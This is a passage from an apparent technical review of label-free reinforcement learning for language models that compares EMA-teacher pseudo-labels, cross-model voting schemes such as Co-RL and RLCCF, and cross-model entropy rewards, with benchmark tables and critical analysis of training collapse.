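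Rewarding agreement can also narrow the range of answers that the policy produces. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 83 AMC problems without their answers and sampled 64 rollouts per problem. Rewarding agreement across paraphrases gave an average accuracy of 45.8 percent, slightly above the 44.4 percent from majority voting. But the share of problems that at least one rollout solved fell from 75.9 percent before training to 73.5 percent, while majority voting raised it to 85.5 percent. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the share fell slightly, from 86.7 percent before training to 84.3 percent.

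## Taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model

With paraphrased questions, the same weights still produce every label. Co-rewarding-II, the second method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the original wording and takes labels from an *EMA teacher*, a copy of the policy whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights during training. A sudden change in the policy therefore affects the labels only gradually.

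### One training step with a moving teacher

GRPO usually keeps a second model in memory anyway, the reference model for the KL penalty. Co-rewarding-II uses this model as the teacher, so it needs no third model and no second optimiser. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for a question.
2. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the policy's.
3. The teacher writes eight rollouts of its own, and their majority vote becomes the pseudo-label.
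4. Each of the policy's rollouts earns 1 if its answer matches the label, and GRPO computes the advantages within the policy's group.
5. The optimiser updates the policy.

Most of the extra compute goes to sampling, because the method draws 16 rollouts per question instead of the 8 that majority voting uses. The KL penalty also changes, because its reference model is now updated during training. The penalty pulls the policy towards an average of its own past, so it resists fast changes more than slow ones. Its coefficient is only 0.001, compared with 0.005 for the paraphrase method.

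The idea comes from image recognition. Mean Teacher (2017) trained a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones by making its predictions match those of an averaged copy of itself. BYOL (2020) and DINO (2021) used no labels and trained a network to match its averaged copy's output for a differently cropped or coloured version of the same image. Zhang and colleagues name BYOL and DINO as inspirations. But those methods learn image features, which have no right or wrong answer, so their success is little evidence that an averaged language model will vote for the right answer.

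### How fast the teacher moves

At each update, the teacher's weights become

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha_k \cdot \text{teacher} + (1-\alpha_k)\cdot \text{policy}.$$

The averaging weight $\alpha_k$ rises during the run, so the teacher follows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. MMPretrain, a library of image models, documents a cosine schedule of this kind for BYOL. In Co-rewarding-II, the formula for step $k$ of $K$ is

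$$\alpha_k = 1-\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right),$$

with $\alpha_{\text{start}}=0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{end}}=0.9999$. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a schedule from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the printed formula starts at 0.9901 and ends at exactly 1, where the teacher stops moving.

Multiplying $\alpha_k$ over all the steps gives the share of the teacher's weights that still comes from the starting model. With one update per step, this is about 37 percent after a 200-step run and about 23 percent after a 300-step run. A schedule that really ran from 0.99 to 0.9999 would give 36 and 22 percent, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The shape of the schedule matters much more, as a comparison with a constant weight of 0.99 shows for a 300-step run:

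| Origin of the final teacher's weights | Cosine schedule | Constant 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23% | 5% |
| Policy at steps 1–100 | 33% | 8% |
| Policy at steps 101–200 | 36% | 23% |
| Policy at steps 201–300 | 8% | 63% |

These are shares of the weights, and the teacher's answers needn't divide up in the same way.

The percentages also depend on how often the teacher is updated. The paper's pseudocode updates the teacher inside the loop over questions. Taken literally, with 128 questions per step, this means the teacher's starting weights would contribute only 28 percent of its weights after the first step, and the teacher would have almost no lag early in the run. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, since it also updates the policy after every question. Anyone reproducing the method should check the update frequency in the released code, because it determines whether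 the teacher changes slowly.

### No lag, a moving teacher and a frozen teacher

An EMA teacher starts as an exact copy of the policy, so it initially has no information that the policy lacks. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* splits the error of a majority vote into bias, where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and random variation, where a vote over a few rollouts misses the most likely answer. According to the paper, the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. The teacher starts with the same bias as the policy, and in the two-answer analysis of Yang and colleagues, two identical models gain nothing from labelling each other. The teacher's lag can help only later in training. For example, if the policy starts to give the same answer to every question, the lag can keep that answer out of the labels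 for a while.

Zhang and colleagues compared the moving teacher with two extremes. Majority voting has no lag, since the current policy supplies the labels. A frozen teacher keeps the starting weights for the whole run. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k:

| Source of the labels | Label accuracy during training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
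| Current policy | Rises briefly, then falls to near zero | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 11.25 |
| Moving teacher | Rises steadily | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 16.35 |
| Frozen teacher | Nearly flat | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 | 15.94 |

The scores in the first row must come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. On MATH500, the frozen teacher does about as well as that checkpoint. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that stored labels are more stable than fresh votes and perform comparably.

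A frozen teacher's labels can't get worse or better. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they stayed about 25 percent correct throughout, while the slowly updated teacher's labels kept improving. This improvement is hard to explain if the policy learns each question separately, because it would then mostly settle on the answers the starting model already preferred. More likely, what the policy learns from questions with correct labels carries over to other questions, and the teacher's labels improve as it is updated from the policy.

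The 5.6-point advantage over the frozen teacher on GSM8K is well outside the sampling error for 1,319 questions. The differences of 2.6 points on MATH500 and 0.4 on AIME 2024 could easily be noise. But Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison for Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on both MATH and DAPO-14k. Over four mathematics benchmarks, the moving teacher scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. The ablation freezes the KL reference along with the labels, but the KL coefficient is so small that the labels probably account for most of the effect.

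*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes CANON, a method that trains a model without rewards. In its standard recipe, the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model. The teacher is given the question and the majority answer, and the policy, which gets only the question, learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. When the teacher and the policy shared parameters instead, they degenerated together. This is further evidence against a teacher with no lag, but it doesn't show whether a slowly updated teacher is better than a frozen one.

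### Comparison with the answer key

Zhang and colleagues draw attention to the score of 94.01 on GSM8K, because training on the same questions with ground-truth reward reached only 87.19. The harder tests favour the answer key in almost every case:

| Policy and benchmark | Majority vote | Moving teacher | Teacher and paraphrases | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
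| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | 91.66 | 94.01 | 92.27 | 87.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 11.25 | 16.35 | 17.71 | 24.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | 64.06 | 91.89 | 90.45 | 85.14 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 9.17 | 14.27 | 15.10 | 20.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 70.96 | 78.62 | 76.95 | 78.17 |
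| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 8.74 | 8.02 | 8.13 | 9.17 |

Qwen3-8B-Base scores lower when trained with labels from the moving teacher than with the answer key, by 6.0 points on MATH500, 7.4 on AMC and 8.2 on AIME 2024. On MATH500, training with the answer key raises the model's score by 14.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the moving teacher and 6.2 for majority voting.

GSM8K results are weak evidence that a method beats ground-truth reward. Majority voting also beats ground-truth reward on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B-Base, in a run that later collapsed. Before training, this model scores 72.4 on MATH500's competition problems but only 27.8 on GSM8K's grade-school problems. It can presumably do the arithmetic, so much of the low score probably comes from how it presents its answers, which training can fix even when many labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that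 GSM8K is easy enough for label-free training to bring out abilities the model already has.

The paper reports an average relative gain of 12.9 percent for the moving teacher over the best label-free baselines, across the three models and four mathematics benchmarks. The gain calculated from the published scores is about 6.4 percent if the baseline is the best competing score on each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report 7.3 percent in their conference slides, which leave out AIME 2024.

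The advantage is smaller when the training questions come from MATH. Qwen3-8B-Base then scores 80.8 on MATH500 with the moving teacher, one point above majority voting and slightly below swapped paraphrase labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the moving teacher does worse than majority voting on MATH500 (73.6 against 74.4). It also lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score from 44.8 before training to 37.5, while majority voting lowers it only to 43.4. The paper's claim that the method preserves general ability therefore doesn't hold for every model.

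But a slowly updated teacher may preserve more variety in the answers. In the test-time experiment on 83 AMC problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.0 percent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts after training with the moving teacher, up from 75.9 percent before. Training with paraphrases had lowered this share slightly. With the moving teacher, the average accuracy of a single attempt was 41.6 percent, below the 44.4 percent from majority voting. Qwen3-8B-Base also solved more problems at least once but had a lower average than with majority voting.

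### Adding paraphrases to the teacher

Co-rewarding-III combines the teacher with the paraphrases of Co-rewarding-I. The policy and the teacher each generate eight rollouts for the original question and eight for the rewritten one, 32 in total. The teacher's vote on the rewritten question labels the policy's rollouts on the original, and its vote on the original labels the policy's rollouts on the rewritten question. Each label therefore comes from a different wording and different weights than the rollouts it is applied to.

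On DAPO-14k, the combination clearly improves on paraphrases alone, which collapsed there. It scores 81.6 on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 79.2 for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 78.4 and 73.8 for paraphrases alone. It differs little from the teacher alone. MATH500 scores rise by 1.0 and 1.4 points for the Qwen models and fall by 1.2 for Llama. For all three models, GSM8K scores fall by 1.4 to 1.7 points and AIME 2024 scores rise by at most 1.4.

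The clearest gain over the teacher alone is for Llama trained on MATH, whose score rises from 49.8 to 51.6 on MATH500 and from 22.6 to 25.5 on AMC. Zhang and colleagues calculate an average relative gain of 1.7 percent over the teacher alone. To achieve this, the method doubles the number of rollouts per original question and needs a rewriter to paraphrase the questions. A rewrite that changes the answer still produces a wrong label, however reliable the teacher is.

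### Prevented or postponed

Zhang and colleagues report that training with the moving teacher stayed stable for every model and training set, while majority voting collapsed in several runs of the same length. Under majority voting, the reward quickly reached the maximum and responses became short, whereas with the teacher the reward rose gradually and responses kept a moderate length. Extra rollouts alone probably don't explain the difference, because Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *M-GRPO* that majority voting with more rollouts collapses more slowly but still collapses.

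But the runs with the moving teacher lasted only 100 to 330 steps, or roughly two to four passes through each data set. The cosine schedule makes them even less informative about long training. If a policy began to drift at step 200 of a 300-step run, only 8 percent of the final teacher's weights would come from after that point, so the run would end before the drift had much effect on the labels.

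A longer run needs a different schedule for updating the teacher. Stretching the same schedule to 1,000 steps would leave less than 1 percent of the starting model in the final teacher, so the teacher would have much more time to pick up the policy's mistakes. Freezing the teacher after 300 steps would keep later mistakes out of the labels but also stop the labels from improving.

A teacher that keeps updating eventually follows the policy. With a constant averaging weight of 0.99, if the policy changed abruptly and then stayed the same, its new weights would make up half of the teacher's after 69 steps. During this time, the teacher's labels can correct the policy only if some rollouts still match them. Once none do, only the weak KL penalty pulls the policy back, while the teacher keeps moving towards the policy.

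Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, compared schedules for updating the teacher in runs of 100 and 300 steps, though with correct answers available. They trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The teacher usually saw a successful solution from the same group of rollouts, and the policy learned to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that solution.

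| How the teacher changes | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the policy every 2 steps | 22.5 | – |
| Takes in 4 percent of the policy every step | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Copies the policy every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| Never changes | 69.7 | 72.5 |

Copying the policy into the teacher every 50 steps looked best after 100 steps, but in the longer run accuracy fell to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues trace this to the copy made at step 150, when the policy was temporarily unstable, so the unstable version became the training target. Training on this schedule collapsed with all three random seeds, and again with all three on biology questions.

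The moving average didn't collapse, but in the 300-step run its accuracy fell from a peak of 79.8 percent to 71.3. The policy's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the teacher gradually absorbing the policy's drift. They conclude that a teacher needs periods when it stays fixed. Their 100-step results only partly support this, because copying the policy into the teacher every 3 to 20 steps also keeps the teacher fixed between copies, yet it scored lower than the moving average. Their average also moved much faster than the one in Co-rewarding-II, which takes in at most about 1 percent of the policy per update, so their results may overstate how quickly a slower teacher would drift.

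Their own method copies the policy only after a minimum wait, and only if the average reward has improved since the last copy and the longest responses aren't too long relative to the average length. It made three copies in 300 steps and finished at 80.6 percent. Without the reward condition, training collapsed at step 218. Relying on this condition is a problem when there is no answer key, because the reward then measures agreement with the teacher. It can rise because the policy has learned the teacher's wrong answers, and the condition would still allow the copy.

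Bai and colleagues tested a moving teacher without an answer key, setting each label by a vote that combines rollouts from the policy and the teacher, an averaged copy of the policy. Of 32 rollouts per question, 24 come from the policy and 8 from the copy. If all 8 of the copy's rollouts give the right answer, a single wrong answer needs more than two-thirds of the policy's rollouts to win, instead of more than half. This makes a wrong majority less likely, but a policy that has mostly collapsed can still determine its own label.

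On MATH500, the majority-vote baseline for Qwen3-4B-Base reached 79.2 percent at its best checkpoint but ended at 47.5. With the pooled vote, the final checkpoint scored 79.7, and adding a filter that removes unusually low-entropy rollouts made almost no difference (79.75). The teacher therefore preserved the baseline's peak accuracy on this benchmark without raising it much.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) concludes that all methods that derive rewards from a model's own outputs eventually collapse, regardless of tuning, because they amplify the model's existing preferences even where those are wrong. An averaged copy of the policy adds no outside information, so the argument plausibly applies to Co-rewarding-II as well. A direct test would keep updating the teacher at a constant rate for a thousand steps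 or more and track the accuracy of its labels on questions with known answers.

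## Rewarding agreement between separately trained models

An averaged copy of the policy starts with the policy's own mistakes. A model that another company trained on other data makes at least some different mistakes, so its answers can correct the policy from the first step. Three recent methods build a reward from such a model. In Co-RL, two models train together, and each model's majority vote is the label for the other. RLCCF (Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback) takes a weighted vote over rollouts from several models and trains every model on the winning answer. Cross-Model Entropy rewards a response for being likely under a second model. Because it doesn't compare answers, it also works when a question has no short final answer.

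Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested how well agreement between separate models predicts correctness before any of them trains on it. Four large models from different developers each solved every problem once. On MATH500, all four gave the same answer to 85 percent of the problems, and that answer was right 99.5 percent of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time. Liu looked at the unanimous mistakes and found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the default textbook unit. (The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only about 37 percent, which is surprisingly low for models of this size, so cut-off or misread answers may have distorted these figures.)

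In a smaller training experiment, Liu fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of peer models. This produced most of the gain that correct labels produced.

### One question under two voting rules

In Co-RL, the two models share no weights or gradients, and both votes happen before either model changes. GRPO computes the advantages within each model's own group of rollouts.

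Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, introduced RLCCF, which gives all the models the same label. It first computes each model's *self-consistency*, the share of its rollouts that give its most common answer. Every rollout then counts in proportion to its model's self-consistency. With $SC_n$ as the self-consistency of model $n$ and $c_n(a)$ as the number of its rollouts that give answer $a$, the label is the answer with the highest score

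$$\sum_{n} SC_n \cdot c_n(a).$$

The correct answer to the continued-fraction question is 142, and the common wrong answer is 109. Suppose model A answers 109 in six of eight rollouts and 142 in two, while model B answers 142 in five and 109 in three.

Under Co-RL, A gets the correct label, 142, because that is B's majority answer. B gets the wrong label, 109, because that is A's.

Under RLCCF, A's self-consistency is 6/8 = 0.75 and B's is 5/8 = 0.625. The scores are

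- for 109: 0.75 × 6 + 0.625 × 3 = 6.375
- for 142: 0.75 × 2 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.625

so both models get the wrong label. The advantages compare as follows:

| Model | Answer | Rollouts | Own vote | Co-RL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 142 (correct) | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| A | 109 | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| B | 142 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| B | 109 | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

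Co-RL pushes A towards the correct answer and B away from it, while RLCCF pushes both away. Ordinary majority voting would at least have kept B favouring the correct answer. Co-RL's good effect on A may not last. The shares add up to 0.875, and if they are the models' true probabilities, the theorem of Yang and colleagues predicts that both models end up wrong.

The example is hard because both models make the same mistake. Suppose B's three wrong rollouts give 33 instead of 109. The score for 109 drops to 4.5, just below the 4.625 for 142, so RLCCF gives both models the correct label. Co-RL still gives A the correct label and B the label 109, but B never produces 109, so all of B's rewards are 0 and B doesn't change.

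### Co-RL's results on mathematics, code and science

Yang and colleagues trained on the MATH problems of difficulty levels 3 to 5, with 12 rollouts per question from each model and two passes through the data. Each pair had one Qwen and one Llama model of similar size. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside Qwen2.5-7B. Their main results come from a variant, Co-RL+, in which one model of each pair reads a rewritten version of every question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these versions, and all 300 sampled rewrites kept the original answer. By the rule of thumb used earlier for paraphrases, this puts the rate of changed answers below about 1 percent.

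The evaluation covers three mathematics benchmarks, three for code and one for science. The first four columns of scores are averages over all seven:

| Policy | Before training | Majority vote | Co-RL+ | Answer key | MATH500, vote | MATH500, Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
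| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 55.6 |

Co-RL+ scores 3.0 to 7.9 points higher than the untrained models and 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best competing label-free method for each model. One competitor, the moving-teacher method of Zhang and colleagues, averages 1.1 to 3.7 points lower than Co-RL+.

By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained as a pair both score about 22 points higher on MATH500 than the same models trained with majority voting. Under majority voting, Qwen's accuracy collapsed and Llama's declined steadily. The table shows MATH500 gaps of only 2.0 and 4.6 points for these two models, presumably because its majority-vote scores come from earlier checkpoints. The gain from a peer model should therefore be a few points for someone who can pick the best checkpoint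 with a few known answers, and larger for someone who has no way to tell when to stop training.

Co-RL+ also scores higher on average than training with the answer key for all four models. But majority voting matches the answer key for the two 3B models, which suggests that the answer-key runs were not very strong. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the answer key scores higher on all three mathematics benchmarks. Co-RL+ has the higher average only because it scores 31.3 against 24.2 on GPQA-Diamond, and without that benchmark its average is 0.7 points lower. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 and the sampling error is more than 3 points.

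The rewritten questions may contribute little. Qwen2.5-7B averages 58.2 when it trains with Llama and both read the original questions, compared with 58.3 for Co-RL+. Across the four models, Yang and colleagues found that average accuracy rose when two separately updated models labelled each other, rose again when they came from different families, and was highest with rewritten questions. The total increase from majority voting to Co-RL+ is 1.9 points. Co-RL also did better in a test with matched budgets, so the increase doesn't come just from training twice as many models.

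Co-RL also averaged higher than CoMAS (63.0 against 58.9) on the same benchmarks, using a mixture of 2,000 training problems. In CoMAS, several copies of a model discuss a problem and one of them scores the contributions. Most of the difference came from MATH500 (68.6 against 55.8) and the code benchmark MBPP (68.0 against 59.2). The CoMAS scores come from its own paper, so small differences in set-up may have affected the result.

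### One label from four models

Yuan and colleagues trained four models from different developers for three passes over 700 MATH problems, 100 from each of seven subject areas. Each model generated 16 rollouts per question, which gave 64 for the pooled vote, and then trained on its own 16. For comparison, they trained each model separately with majority voting over 64 of its own rollouts. RLCCF thus used a quarter as many rollouts to train all four models.

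The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. "Simple pool" is RLCCF without the self-consistency weights.

| Policy | Before training | Own vote | Simple pool | Weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 39.74 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 37.44 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.54 | 39.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.09 | 25.51 |
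| Vote of all four after training | 48.70 | 48.06 | 49.61 | 50.90 |

The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 16.72 percent over the untrained models, or about 5.3 points. Training each model on its own vote gives most of that, and the pool adds 0.9 points on average. Without the weights, the pool does slightly worse than a model's own vote for both Qwen and InternLM.

The last row contains a more distinctive result. When the four trained models vote together on the test questions, RLCCF raises their accuracy by 2.2 points, while separate training with majority voting lowers it by 0.6. In the one example that Yuan and colleagues examine closely, separate training made each model more consistent, but the models favoured different answers, whereas RLCCF moved them towards the same correct answer. The drop of 0.6 is weak evidence that separate training does harm, because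 a single AIME problem accounts for more than the whole drop. The rise of 2.2 is somewhat better supported, since it comes mainly from AMC and OlympiadBench, which have more problems.

Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency correlates with accuracy on MATH500, with coefficients from 0.89 to 0.99 for the four models. But these correlations are across questions within each model, and the vote uses the weights to compare different models on the same question. A model that tends to be more consistent than the others at the same accuracy would get too much weight, even if its own accuracy rises with its consistency.

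The weights also matter if one model collapses. A model that gives the same answer in a share $f$ of its rollouts adds to that answer's score in proportion to $f^2$, because $f$ determines both the number of votes and the weight of each vote. If one of the four models answers "0" in all 16 rollouts, that answer scores 16 points. The other three can outvote it only if each gives the correct answer in at least 10 of its 16 rollouts (3 × 10 × 0.625 = 18.75). In an unweighted vote, 6 of 16 would be enough. Self-consistency rises during label-free training whether or not the answers are right, so the weights become less informative when a model starts to fail. RLCCF stayed stable in these experiments, but the runs lasted only roughly 260 steps of eight questions each.

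The theoretical argument for pooling is inconclusive. It treats answers as points in a continuous space and assumes that each model's bias is independent of the others and zero on average, so that the biases cancel when there are many models. That assumption rules out shared errors. The argument also relies on averaging answers, which voting doesn't do. If half of the rollouts give 109 and the other half give 175, the mean is 142, but 142 gets no votes.

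### Weaker and stronger partners

If the second model is weaker than the policy, many of its labels will be worse than the policy's own vote. Yang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B can still learn from such a partner. The scores are averages over their seven benchmarks:

| Source of the labels for Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| Its own majority vote | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a teacher | 55.8 |
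| Qwen2.5-3B, with both models training each other | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with both models training each other | 58.2 |
| Answer key | 57.9 |

Joint training also improved the 3B model, from 42.1 to 47.8. Training the 7B model on labels from the 3B model gave it about one point more than training on its own vote, and joint training added another 1.6. A likely explanation is that the partner's labels get better as it learns, just as Zhang and colleagues' moving teacher did better than a frozen one.

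As the earlier analysis suggested, a weaker partner can still help if its mistakes differ from the policy's. Llama may be an example. Before training, it scored 49.6 on MATH500, below Qwen2.5-3B's 55.8, but it was the better partner for Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's mistakes overlapping less with Qwen's. However, Llama's advantage as a partner was only 0.8 points, and the two partners also differ in size and earlier training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen base models had not.

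The experiment doesn't show how weak a partner can be. On MATH500, whose questions are like those in training, the untrained 3B and 7B models are only 2.8 points apart, so the 3B model's first labels can't have been much worse than the 7B model's own. Liu notes that a panel's vote doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. The same problem would arise in RLCCF, where three weak models could outvote one strong model on most hard questions.

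The mathematics results also suggest that the weaker partner gains more from joint training. On MATH500, Co-RL+ beats majority voting by 5.0 and 4.6 points for the two Llama models, but by 0.2 and 2.0 for the stronger Qwen models they trained with. In RLCCF, the two models that did worst with their own votes, GLM and Llama, gained about 1.5 points from pooling, while Qwen and InternLM gained 0.3 or less. For someone who only wants to improve their strongest model, the main benefit of training a weaker one alongside it is stability.

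Partners can also have different specialities. Yuan and colleagues trained a mathematics model and a coding model, both from the Qwen2.5 family, on 100 problems from each field. Each model did well only in its own field when trained alone, but the two improved steadily on the mixed problems when trained together. The model that specialises in a problem's field will usually be more consistent, so it gets more weight. This experiment is the clearest case for self-consistency weights, although the models were tested on the same problems they were trained on.

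### Three models in a ring, and models that read images

Co-RL extends to three models by arranging them in a ring, in which A's vote labels B's rollouts, B's vote labels C's, and C's vote labels A's. Each label comes from only one model's vote, so adding a third model doesn't make any single label more reliable. But a mistake has to pass through two other models before it comes back as a label to the model that made it.

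Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a ring with a third small model, which was Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini-Instruct or Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct. All five models improved on their starting scores. Four beat majority voting by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Qwen3-1.7B matched it. It's unclear whether the third model helped the other two. With Qwen3-1.7B in the ring, Llama averaged 44.7, up from 43.9 in the two-model runs, but Qwen2.5-3B averaged 48.5, down from 49.3. The two-model runs also used rewritten questions, so these differences may not be due to the third model.

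The method also worked on models that answer questions about images. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-VL models with InternVL3.5 models, which differ in both image encoder and language model. Co-RL raised average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks by 1.6 to 4.4 points. It beat majority voting in six of eight combinations of model and training set, and lost by less than 0.2 points in the other two. Its largest margin over majority voting was 6.5 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in a case where training with majority voting had lowered the model's score below its score before training.

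### Rewarding likelihood under another model

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out requests such as explaining herd immunity or describing a book. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model to score the text directly. This model, the *verifier*, stays frozen. It reads the prompt $x$ and the policy's response, split into the verifier's own tokens $z_1,\dots,z_S$, and the reward is the average log-probability it gives to those tokens:

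$$r = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log P_{\text{verifier}}(z_s \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{s-1})$$

A token contributes −0.1 to the sum if the verifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and −4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Cross-Model Entropy is the negative of this average, so a low value means a high reward. The verifier only has to process the response once, without generating a judgment or an answer.

The main experiments use a token-level version, in which each token gets its own reward. This gives the policy more detailed feedback than one reward per response. If the two models split text into tokens differently, each verifier token's log-probability is divided among the policy's tokens according to how many characters they share. GRPO compares the rewards of tokens at the same position in different responses to the same prompt. But position 50, for example, may fall in the middle of a definition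 in one response and at the start of a list in another, so some of the differences in reward reflect only where a sentence begins. A token also gets no penalty if it leads to a bad continuation.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from the UltraFeedback instruction dataset, without using its preference ratings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared responses to 805 test prompts. A win rate of 50 percent means that they favored neither side overall.

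| Starting model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the developer's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2 | 9.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B, after supervised fine-tuning | 61.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3 | (same model) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5 | (same model) |

The reward improves every model, but the last column shows that it is no substitute for ordinary instruction tuning in the first three. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the 44.0 for OLMo as matching DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so 44.0 is a clear loss, though a respectable one for a method that uses no preference data. The gains for the two models that were already instruction-tuned are within two standard errors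 of zero.

They also varied the verifier while keeping Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy. A verifier with random weights still gave a win rate of 55.8 percent against the starting model, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier's training. Using the policy's own starting model as the verifier gave 63.0 percent, and the largest verifier, from Google's Gemma family, gave 70.0 percent. Most of the gain over 50 percent therefore doesn't require a second model. The remaining 7 points could come from the Gemma model's different training or from its greater ability. A larger Qwen verifier gave no additional gain, which is some evidence that greater ability alone isn't enough.

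### What likelihood favours besides correctness

A verifier may give a response high probability because it is correct or because its wording is familiar. Suppose a 40-token answer contains one factual token, to which the verifier gives a probability of 0.6 if it is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. The mistake lowers the average log-probability by $\ln(12)/40$, or 0.062, and would lower it less in a longer answer. If more conventional phrasing raises the probability of each of the other 39 tokens from 0.70 to 0.75, the average rises by 0.067. The wrong answer in familiar words then gets a higher reward than the right answer in slightly unusual ones.

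The reward also discourages variety. For the total log-probability of a response, Gorbett and Shirazi show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = -\,\text{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{verifier}) - \text{entropy of the policy}.$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the verifier, and the second pushes it to be less varied than the verifier. For example, if the verifier gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that copies these probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, while a policy that always gives the first response gets −0.69. The best policy under this reward therefore always gives the verifier's most likely response.

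Because the reward is averaged per token, it also depends on the answer's length. Stock phrases after a short answer are easy to predict, so adding them can raise the average. In one published sample, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is asked for the capital of Australia, names Canberra and stops. The trained model also names Canberra, but falsely adds that it is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. In another sample, the trained OLMo model follows the usual textbook steps to solve $3x+10=5(x-2)$, but replaces the left side with a copy of the right, arrives at $0=-10$ and concludes that $x=0$. The correct answer is $x=10$. Models this small make such mistakes anyway, so the samples don't prove that the reward caused them, but the reward does little to prevent them.

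The evaluation may miss this kind of harm. Language-model judges can also favor fluent, detailed text, and the reported win rates aren't corrected for length. A test on questions with known answers would show whether the answers are more accurate or only better written.

A frozen verifier can't drift along with the policy, which rules out one route to collapse. Repetition remains a risk, as it was for the confidence rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they trained for only one pass through 5,000 prompts. They rely on a KL penalty to limit drift towards the verifier, but their appendix lists the penalty's coefficient as zero. The appendix also names a smaller verifier than the main text does, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to resolve both discrepancies.

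## Giving one model two roles or two prompts

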